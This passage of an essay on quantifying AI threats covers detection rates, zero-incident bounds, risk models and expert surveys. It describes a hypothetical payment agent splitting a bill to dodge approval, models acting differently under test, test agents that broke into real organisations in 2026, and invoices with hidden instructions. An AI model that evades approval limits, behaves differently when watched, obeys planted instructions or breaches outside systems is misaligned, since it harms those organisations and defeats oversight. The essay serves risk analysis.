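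AI also affects how easily attackers can be detected. Attackers who ask one another for advice risk interception, and a chatbot lets them ask fewer people. But a hosted chatbot keeps records, as the Austrian case illustrates. A model running on the attacker's own computer doesn't send its records to anyone, and by April 2026 some Islamic State supporters were recommending such models for that reason. Police and intelligence agencies can also use AI to search messages and financial records much faster, though this intrudes on privacy and could lead them to accuse innocent people.

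### Threats with no human attacker

AI can cause harm that nobody intends. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, without a malicious actor directing them. Kapoor and colleagues' method covers only intentional misuse. Tse and colleagues include misaligned models among their sources of threat, alongside human error and unexpected interactions between a system and its surroundings. But they leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they know of no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. They may be right about release, but that doesn't establish how large the danger of losing control is for any model, open or closed.

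For an AI system acting on its own, the analyst asks about tendencies, access and opportunity instead of the motive and resources considered for human actors. These questions follow from the conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues name. Capability matters in both cases.

Suppose the town tells its agent to clear a backlog by Friday. A supplier has sent a bill for 1,800 dollars, and the agent needs approval to pay any bill of 1,000 dollars or more. It splits the bill into two payments of 900 dollars, though nobody has tricked it and it gains nothing by doing so.

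- *Tendency* is how often the agent does this, and under which instructions. A tester can measure it by changing the deadline, the wording and the size of the bill, and counting the results. It isn't necessary to decide whether the agent "wants" anything.
- *Access* is what the agent can reach, such as the bank account, the supplier records and its own settings.
- *Opportunity* is whether a situation arises in which the action is possible and nothing stops it. Here, the payment software checks each payment separately and never adds them up.

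A human attacker has to find the town, get in and avoid arrest. The agent is already inside and works all day, so even a very rare tendency can matter. If it mishandles one bill in 100,000, and a thousand towns each use it for 12,500 bills a year, there will be

1,000 × 12,500 / 100,000 = 125

mishandled bills a year. A test on 1,000 bills would probably find none. The errors may also be correlated, since the towns all use the same model.

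Tendencies are also difficult to measure because, as Tse and colleagues note, leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Access is much easier to establish, since the town can read the agent's permissions. When evidence about tendencies is poor, the analyst can assume that the agent will sometimes misbehave and ask what it could reach if it did.

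The baseline also differs, because the analyst compares a human attacker's use of AI with using a search engine or an accomplice, but compares the agent with whoever would otherwise do the job. The clerk who used to pay the bills also made mistakes and could have stolen, but she handled only one town's bills and knew when something looked odd.

Both sets of questions apply to many threats. A thief who hides instructions in an invoice supplies the motive, but the theft succeeds only if the agent tends to obey such text and has the authority to pay. The town can do little about the thief, but it can require a clerk to approve any new bank details, which would block the theft whether or not the agent obeyed the instructions.

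## What a lack of recorded cases shows

Suppose the town has used its payment agent for three years and nobody has recorded a theft. The safeguards may be working, but the record would look the same if thieves had not yet noticed the agent, or if they had taken money that nobody missed. An analyst can calculate how often thefts could happen without the town recording one in three years.

### What three quiet years rule out

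Suppose that events happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, that people detect and record a share *d* of them, and that the observation lasts *T* years. The expected number of recorded cases is r × d × T. To find the chance of having none, divide the period into *n* short intervals. The chance of a recorded case in any one interval is about rdT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is

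(1 − rdT/n)ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

P(no recorded case) = exp(−rdT)

If a town averaged one theft a year and detected every theft, the chance of recording none in three years would be exp(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be lower. One theft a year is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate. In general, after T years with no recorded cases, the bound is 3/(dT) cases a year, where d is the fraction of cases detected. The numerator is 3 because exp(−3) is about 0.05.

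| Years of exposure | Share detected | 95% upper bound on events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 |

Medicine applies a version of this rule to operations instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after *n* operations without a particular complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n. After 300 operations without the complication, for example, a surgeon can't rule out a risk of one in a hundred.

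The rule is least helpful for catastrophes. If society could accept a catastrophe at most once a century, analysts using the rule would need 300 years without one, during which any case would have been detected, to rule out a higher rate.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate. Suppose one safeguard had one accident in 1,000 uses and another had none in 1,000. An analyst who estimates the first risk by counting gets 0.1%, and one who uses the upper bound for the second gets 0.3%, so the safeguard with no accidents looks three times as risky. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of incoherent comparisons like this, and adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also argues that these bounds can backfire in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative".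 It recommends starting from what people already know about the rate and updating that with the record of zero events.

For example, suppose an analyst initially thinks that one theft a year and one theft a century are equally likely rates. After three years with no recorded thefts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 5% if the town detects every theft, but only to about 36% if it detects a fifth of them.

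### How much goes undetected

The formula contains *r* and *d* only as a product, so we can't tell from a lack of recorded cases whether the events are rare or people rarely notice them. Evidence about detection has to come from another source.

The share of cases that are detected varies greatly with the kind of harm. People would notice an attack that cut off a city's water, but they may miss espionage because spies try to leave no trace. Detection can also take years, as it apparently did with Boko Haram's use of AI.

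A company can miss serious incidents even in systems it monitors. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the breaches dated back as far as April, but that Anthropic found them only when it audited 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," said Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, who added that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is.

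Anthropic's audit used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a fourth incident, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The company found it in August while assembling material for METR. The incident had happened in January, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026), so it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anyone who concluded before August that Anthropic had no incidents, or only three, in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong.

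Delays like these make the most recent months the least informative. An analyst can use a lower *d* for those months, or leave them out of *T* until investigators have had time to find any cases that occurred then.

### When the clock starts

*T* includes only time during which the event could have happened. A town that installed its AI agent last spring can't count the previous twenty years as evidence that the agent won't pay a false invoice. *T* should start when people get access to a system with the necessary capability, and restart when a new model or permission makes the attack substantially easier.

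Pooling many users increases exposure, but not always by as much as it seems. A thousand towns that use the same agent for six months have 500 town-years of exposure. If the towns were independent and detected every theft, a record with no thefts would imply a rate of at most 0.006 per town per year. But the towns aren't independent, because they share one agent. They could all go six months without a theft because nobody had yet found a trick that works on it.

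The formula also assumes a constant rate. Suppose instead that the use of payment agents doubles every six months for three years, and that expected thefts rise in proportion to use. About half of all use then falls in the last six months, so after three years without a recorded theft, the upper limit on the current rate is about three thefts a year instead of one.

Attackers can change their behaviour quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported cyberattacks in which AI use is known or credibly suspected, lists 27 for 2024. In all of them, AI only assisted a human and did none of the attack work itself. With no recorded cases of AI doing attack work that year, the upper bound is three a year. The database lists 13 such cases for 2025 and 79 for 2026, up to 17 November. The bound described 2024 reasonably well but was useless as a forecast, because the rate of recorded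 cases changed.

### How many known software flaws attackers exploit

Software security is unusual in this field because it has a large set of known weaknesses and records of which ones attackers later used. Researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year in a common catalogue, each with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Each entry describes a weakness found in a real product, but not always a complete method of attacking it.

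Attackers have been observed exploiting only a small share of published software flaws. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* puts the share at about 6%, based on research behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which ranks flaws by how likely attackers are to use them. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, cites a study that found 5%. Empirical Security (2026) gave a lower figure of about 2.5% when it announced a new version of EPSS in May. That is also the score it gave for random guessing on its test, so the figure may describe the test data better than the whole catalogue.

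All of these shares depend on detection, so the true ones are probably higher. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps an official list of exploited flaws, which many organisations use to decide what to fix first. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares this list with attacks on vulnerable machines that Garrity's company, VulnCheck, runs to observe attackers. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against those machines, and only 12 were on CISA's list. That makes *d* about 0.2 for the official list, judged against one company's observations. CISA may have had reasons to leave some out, but anyone who inferred from a flaw's absence that nobody was using it would often have been wrong.

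AI has so far changed the number of known flaws more than the number that attackers use. Garrity found that the number of newly published flaws rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number newly confirmed as exploited rose only 10%, to 495. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Many of the exploited flaws were published in earlier periods, so this ratio is not the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually exploit. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so flaws found with AI could be somewhat more or less attractive to attackers than others.

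Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery is real but overhyped relative to the evidence. That is fair for the period he covers, but it is still early, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation is less reassuring, since it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the share falls. If the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited falls by a third, attackers exploit a third more flaws than before. These data also cover how people found the flaws, so they provide little evidence about whether AI helped anyone attack them.

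The low share is evidence against assuming that every feasible attack will soon happen. But an analyst can't give each AI threat a probability of 2.5% or 6%, because the probability depends on how broadly the threat is defined. The chance that attackers will use one particular flaw in a website tool is a few percent, but they are practically certain to use some flaw in some website tool. Such tools accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data. "An AI agent breaks into a company" is a similarly broad category, while "a thief uses this exact wording to trick this town's agent" is closer to a single flaw.

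### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not appear

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It includes samples of the model's writing but no estimate of how likely any of these misuses was. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

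Outside reactions were split. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment to support it. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reported that academic language researchers had responded mostly negatively, with some claiming that the model was nothing special. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that developers had to consider misuse before releasing anything.

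OpenAI then released the model in stages. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

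By August there was evidence that GPT-2's text could deceive people. In one group of readers, 72% found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had chosen which of the model's samples they saw. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute later trained versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of it. It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

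The lack of cases was weak evidence that the full model would be safe, since the public had not had access to it. Even the largest public version had been available for only about three months. Three months without a recorded case rules out only a rate above about 12 misuses a year if every misuse was detected, and only a rate above about 60 if only a fifth were.

OpenAI had better reasons for releasing the full model. In a survey, people rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the August version's 6.72, so the full model was only slightly more convincing than what was already public. By August, more than five groups had also told OpenAI that they had built equivalent models. Withholding the full model would therefore not have kept the capability from determined people for long.

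The original warning was partly right. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely if the text became more reliable and coherent, and it listed kinds of misuse that did later occur. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes phishing campaigns from 2025 in which attackers used much better models. But nobody has shown that GPT-2 was good enough to cause much of this misuse. Critics were right to ask for a proper assessment, because the announcement did not distinguish what GPT-2 would do from what its successors might.

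### From test results to real intrusions

Concern about AI systems that hack computers by themselves also began with capabilities shown in tests, but real cases followed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic said with high confidence that they were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

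These figures come from Anthropic, whose model, Claude, the attackers used. Anthropic was best placed to see what they did with Claude, but it could not see what they or anyone else did with other models. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes mislabelling public information as secrets it had obtained.

Some analysts had expected little change. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. The 2025 campaign does not refute that assessment, which didn't cover hosted tools such as Claude Code or whole operations run by AI. It does show how much the assessment depended on the balance between attackers and defenders staying much the same. In an announcement written after the event, Anthropic said that its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that in the summer of 2025 it had reported attackers using AI for hacking under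 close human direction. Because this account was written afterward, these signs are weaker evidence of foresight than a dated forecast would be.

Anthropic also said that the AI features the campaign relied on had not existed, or had been much less developed, a year before. In mid-2025, an analyst who counted twenty years without such an attack would have calculated an upper bound of 0.15 attacks a year. Counting only the previous six months would have given an upper bound of six a year, which is much closer to what the evidence could support.

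The next intrusions had no human attacker. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the breach that month. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July and its fourth on 9 September. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test, and Google has also acknowledged an incident. By 1 October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for further cases, and that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe it had found.

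Analysts disagree about what these breaches imply. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that in all the incidents it discusses, developers had deliberately removed safeguards to test the limits of their models. Some of the analysts it interviewed saw the breaches as a warning that future agents might attack something more important, while others doubted forecasts of a society-wide attack because such forecasts tend to be vague. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, the security consultant Daryl Flack warns against treating controlled demonstrations as evidence that AI systems will soon operate at scale beyond human control.

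The July breaches affected real organisations, under conditions less controlled than the developers intended, and they show that such intrusions are feasible. But Flack is right that a test without safeguards doesn't show how often ordinary agents would do the same.

Even the frequency in tests is hard to calculate. Anthropic's first three incidents came from 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000, but the rate among runs with internet access must have been much higher. The tests were supposed to have no access, and only a handful of runs got it by mistake. Runs without access could not have harmed an outside organisation, so they should be excluded, like years before the capability existed.

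### Which signs were informative

In both histories, researchers had shown that a model could do something harmful. Before the espionage campaign, there were also signs that real attackers were using AI for part of the work. In 2019 some people discussed spam, but OpenAI saw nobody building a tool. Evidence that attackers have begun to invest effort is probably more informative than another demonstration, because it bears on intent and usefulness as well as capability.

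The amount of work AI does in each attack is another useful sign. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI did some of the attack work in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 16% of the 80 from 2025 and 45% of the 177 from 2026. Growing publicity is a less likely explanation for the change in these percentages than for the rise in total cases. It could still explain part of the change, since journalists and security firms may be keener to write about an attack that AI largely ran.

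OpenAI has conceded that warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach could have led to an earlier response. Collecting warning signs is therefore not enough if nobody has decided in advance how to respond to them.

The two histories do not show how often warnings about AI come true. People cite them because they are famous, GPT-2 as a false alarm and the 2025 campaign as a confirmation. Even if the two had been picked at random, one success in two would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of warnings recorded at the time they were made, each with a date and clear criteria for fulfilment. They would also have to decide how to score a warning like OpenAI's, which was premature for one model but partly borne out by later ones.

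### Setting indicators in advance

An *indicator* is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that would change the assessment of a threat. Choosing it beforehand matters because people can interpret almost any later event to fit what they already believe about the threat.

OpenAI did some of this in August 2019, when it said that it planned to release the full GPT-2 in a few months, but that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the August version could change the plan. It did not say how much misuse would be enough to change it. A stricter statement would have specified, for example, that one confirmed malicious campaign using the model would delay the release by three months.

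A good indicator is much more likely to appear if the threat is developing than if it isn't. Suppose the town's analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that fraudsters will start targeting payment agents this year. She decides to watch for someone selling a ready-made tool for the purpose. She thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing one if fraudsters are moving in that direction and a 10% chance if they aren't, perhaps because a hoaxer is selling something useless. If a tool appears, the probability becomes

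(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

or 40%. If she looks properly and finds nothing, it falls to about 5%. A sign that would appear almost as often either way, such as a worried newspaper article, would barely move the estimate.

The calculation also shows why an analyst should include signs that would lower concern. If every item on the list can only raise concern, the assessment will go up over time whatever happens. A balanced list for the town might look like this.

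| What the town checks | Raises concern | Lowers concern |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly tests on a copy of the agent | A false invoice succeeds within 20 tries | None succeeds in 1,000 varied tries |
| Quarterly audit of 500 random payments | Any payment to an unknown account | No unexplained payments for a year |
| Reports from other towns with the agent | One confirmed theft | No thefts in a year among towns that carry out the same audit |
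| Criminal markets | A tool with satisfied buyers | Buyers complain that tools stopped working |

Each entry in the last column requires somebody to look. "No complaints from suppliers" is not on the list, because a thief who invents a supplier gives nobody a reason to complain. The thresholds are judgements, and another town might reasonably choose different ones.

Someone also has to be responsible for each check and know what to do when it reaches the threshold. For example, if one test attack succeeds, a clerk might approve every payment until the supplier fixes the agent. Indicators that lower concern should expire when the agent changes, since 1,000 failed attempts against last year's model are weak evidence about this year's.

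### How reporting changes the record

New reporting rules can make a threat look worse when only the share of incidents that people record has changed. Suppose five incidents happen each year and people record one of them. If a new rule leads them to record four, newspapers may report a fourfold rise, though there are still five incidents a year.

Better reporting also makes a lack of recorded cases more informative. Three years without a recorded case limit the rate to five cases a year when *d* is 0.2, but to 1.25 when it is 0.8. People who think a threat is exaggerated therefore have as much reason to support incident reporting as people who fear it, since good reporting would allow a lack of recorded cases to support their view.

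Public records of AI incidents appear to be far from complete. *AI Hacking Incidents* found two or more independent publishers for only 57 of its 289 cases. So little overlap between publishers suggests that cases are missing, just as little overlap between two teams' lists of threats suggests that threats are missing. The overlap might be low because security firms mostly see attacks on their own customers, but the record would still miss attacks on organisations that no such firm watches.

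Developers' reports have no common format either. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use, and said it was working on a framework. Some of what the public knows about OpenAI's agents came from outsiders. Six independent investigators traced the agents' messages to ten further websites. OpenAI had not disclosed this activity, which took place between May and July 2026.

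An organisation can measure its own *d* by planting cases. If the town's auditor slips 50 harmless false invoices into the system and the staff catch 10, the town detects about a fifth of false invoices of that kind. A clever thief's invoices might be harder to spot, so the figure is probably an upper limit for serious fraud. Developers could do the same by adding simulated breaches to their test transcripts and counting how many their monitoring finds. Anthropic got some of this information from a real miss, because its first search found three of the four incidents it now knows about.

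Incident reports would be much more useful if they gave the date of the event as well as the date of discovery, so that analysts could tell how long incidents go unnoticed. Reports that also gave the number of systems the organisation searched, and how many of those could have caused the harm, would help analysts tell whether a growing count comes from more incidents or from more searching.

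## Putting ranges on likelihood and harm

An incident record with no thefts sets an upper limit on how often thefts happen, but it sets no lower limit and doesn't show where the danger is. An analyst can learn more by splitting the threat into steps and estimating a range for each.

### Splitting a threat into steps

The town's analyst wants to estimate the chance that, within a year, a thief will use a false invoice to take money from the AI agent. For each step, she writes down the lowest and highest probability she finds plausible, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

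| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief sends an invoice with hidden instructions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| It gets past the spam filter | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| The agent obeys the instructions | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| The money leaves before anyone stops the payment | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All four | 0.0005 | 0.216 | 432 |

The assumption about earlier steps matters because an invoice that got past the filter is probably better made than most, and so more likely to fool the agent. If she tested the agent on ordinary spam, she would set the third range too low.

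Multiplying the columns gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.216

so the chance of a theft is somewhere between one in 2,000 and better than one in five. If a theft would cost the town between 1,000 and 50,000 dollars, the expected loss is between 50 cents and 10,800 dollars a year. Nobody could set a budget from that.

The split is still useful because the last column of the table shows where more knowledge would narrow the total most. If tests on a copy of the agent showed that it obeys such instructions 20% of the time, the total would run from 0.002 to 0.086, a 43-fold range. Settling the first step at 0.7 would leave a 240-fold range, so the analyst should test the agent before studying crime statistics. The best step to defend may be a different one, because halving any of the four probabilities halves the total. The town should start with whichever is cheapest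 to halve, perhaps by having a clerk confirm every new bank account.

The ends of the range are also less likely than they look, because all four estimates would have to be at their extremes together. The analyst can check this with a simulation that draws a random value from each range, multiplies the four, and repeats this many times. If she draws the values independently and evenly on a logarithmic scale, about nine in ten of the results fall between 0.2% and 5%. But much of this narrowing comes from assuming that the estimates are independent. If she has underestimated how skilled thieves are, she has probably set several of the ranges too low.

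Her total will be too low if she has left out a route. A thief might take over a real supplier's email account, or bribe a clerk. If the route she listed has a 1% chance of success and two that she missed have 2% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 0.049

or nearly five times her estimate, if the routes are independent. Describing the listed route in more detail would not correct this, and might make it worse, because every added step multiplies the total by another number below one. Forgetting an obstacle has the opposite effect, but people who are tracing one route carefully tend to notice the obstacles on it and not the other routes.

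### From benchmark scores to damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this kind of split into a full procedure. The team, from the organisation SaferAI, developed it on cyberattacks and calculates risk as

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(every step succeeds) × damage per success

AI can affect all four terms, and the effects multiply. If it raised each term by 50%, the damage would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), even though no single increase would look dramatic.

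Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. There are 560 possible combinations by their count, so they keep only a small set that is realistic and that AI seems likely to affect. They then estimate the baseline risk, without useful AI, from past incidents and published statistics. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, they gave one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, in a field he knew well.

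Next they need an *indicator*, here meaning a measurement of an AI system from which experts can infer its effect on attacks. They use benchmark scores. For each step, they ask experts how likely a criminal group is to complete it with an AI system if a certain task is the hardest that the system can reliably solve. Asking about tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve, and anyone can then look up a new system's score on it to find the estimated likelihood.

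The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and the researchers then combine the results. For every quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This takes up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also have a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

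In the final step, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damage. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so that person's pessimism about several steps carries through to the total. This partly corrects the fault in the town analyst's simulation.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same team (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) to espionage by a major state. They found that the best AI systems at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers, and no single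 term in the formula accounted for most of the increase.

For these results, nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios. The language model supplied the estimates for the other eight, and one expert looked through them for implausible values. Where both humans and the model gave estimates, they roughly agreed on probabilities, but the humans expected AI to have a larger effect on quantities such as the number of attempts. The humans also disagreed with one another much more about quantities, which have no upper limit, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

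Several features of the method push its totals down. Analysts can add a "leak" term to cover routes nobody has modelled, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also think they probably underestimate the total where a few enormous losses make up much of the harm, because their experts estimate average damage and not the full spread. They favour familiar scenarios, which would exclude an entirely new kind of attack. They also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

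They also describe a trade-off in how finely to split a threat. An expert asked whether a state's hackers could get into a network draws on every route she knows of, including some she could not list. Replacing that question with five narrower ones leaves out any unlisted routes. They advise splitting no further when there are already data on the outcome of a step, or when choosing the parts would introduce more error than it removes.

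The strongest argument for the method is that people could notice if its estimates were wrong. One scenario predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Security companies should be able to detect a rise that large. A forecast that AI will "significantly" help criminals is much harder to refute.

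### Networks of causes

AI companies' thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities rarely involve probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these thresholds and found that most are yes-or-no cut-offs that depend on undefined words such as "meaningful". The company Magic is a partial exception, because its threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws.

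They propose using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow runs from a cause to something it influences. Each node has a table showing how probable its states are, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When evidence arrives about one node, a computer updates the probabilities for all the others. Murray and colleagues use a simple network to combine their estimates. Jackson and colleagues want to go further, with networks that are kept up to date with test results, crime reports and expert opinion.

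A small network for phishing shows what this adds. In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on a link in messages that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose that half of the messages sent to the town are of the AI-written kind, and that 40% of those get past the filter but only 20% of the others do. (These last three figures are invented.) The chance that a given message leads to a click is

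(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.12) = 0.12

An analyst who multiplied the averages for each step, 30% getting past the filter and 33% clicking, would get 9.9%. That estimate is too low because messages that are better at beating the filter are also better at fooling people.

Analysts can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely cause. If somebody at the town clicks, the probability that the message was AI-written rises from 50% to 90% (0.108 ÷ 0.12). They can use it to compare defences before paying for them. A filter that caught AI-written messages as reliably as it catches the others would cut the chance of a click from 12% to 6.6%.

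How much AI adds depends on what the criminal would have done without it. Human experts in the same experiment did about as well as the AI system, so the gain is large for a criminal who would otherwise have sent crude messages to everybody and close to zero for one who already employs a skilled writer.

Jackson and colleagues present their phishing network as an illustration and do not calculate the risk of crossing a threshold. They conclude that there is still no standard way to translate a test result into a probability. They chose cyberattacks because that field has the most data, but even there the data fall short. For example, the number of phishing attacks recorded per quarter rose from 274,681 in 2020 to 1,130,393 in 2025, but the counts don't separate AI's contribution from other changes. They suggest checking a network by giving it only data from before a known event, such as the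 espionage campaign of 2025, and seeing whether it would have predicted the event. Passing that test would not establish how much risk is too much, which they regard as a question for society and not for statisticians.

### What 272 experts believe

In 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the *Delphi method* to ask experts how likely AI risks were to cause different levels of harm. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds with 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

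The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions. It put the probability at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false or misleading information.

"Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". By an estimate that Murray and colleagues cite, cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so AI-enabled attacks could plausibly add $100 billion over five years without killing anybody. The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not the probability of a million deaths, for which the study has no separate figure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may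 have focused on different kinds of harm and that the thresholds may not be equally bad.

The financial threshold was originally 10 billion dollars. The researchers raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap, so an expert who expected a loss of 50 billion had to choose between a category that stopped at 10 billion and one that began at 100 billion.

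The panel was large but not a random sample. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. People who worry about AI risk are probably more likely to choose such work and to answer such a survey. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Earlier research has found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, do.

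The published intervals do not correct for any of this. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far such experts' estimates might be from the truth.

An average can also be far from the typical answer. If 30 of 34 experts give a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other four give it 80%, the mean is 11.2%. That puts the risk above the 10% line, although most of the panel thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. The study's experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, so the spread of answers matters as much as the mean.

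Adding the risks together would be another mistake. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The risks overlap, however, so a single event could count under several categories. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against reading the results as showing that it is high.

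The five risks with the highest average severity in the study scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close together to say which is worst. The study gives better evidence on the effect of precautions, because the same people rated each risk with and without them. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. The survey did not specify any precautions, so the experts probably imagined different ones, but they clearly expected ordinary measures to help.

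MIT Sloan described the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds" in a heading to its summary of the findings. A 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable in other industries. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But engineers can support an aviation estimate with component tests and data from millions of past flights, while the Delphi figures, as Saeri and colleagues say, summarise what experts believe. That is a good reason to investigate the risks, but the figures are a poor basis for measuring how far a company has exceeded a limit.

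### Allowing for a flawed argument

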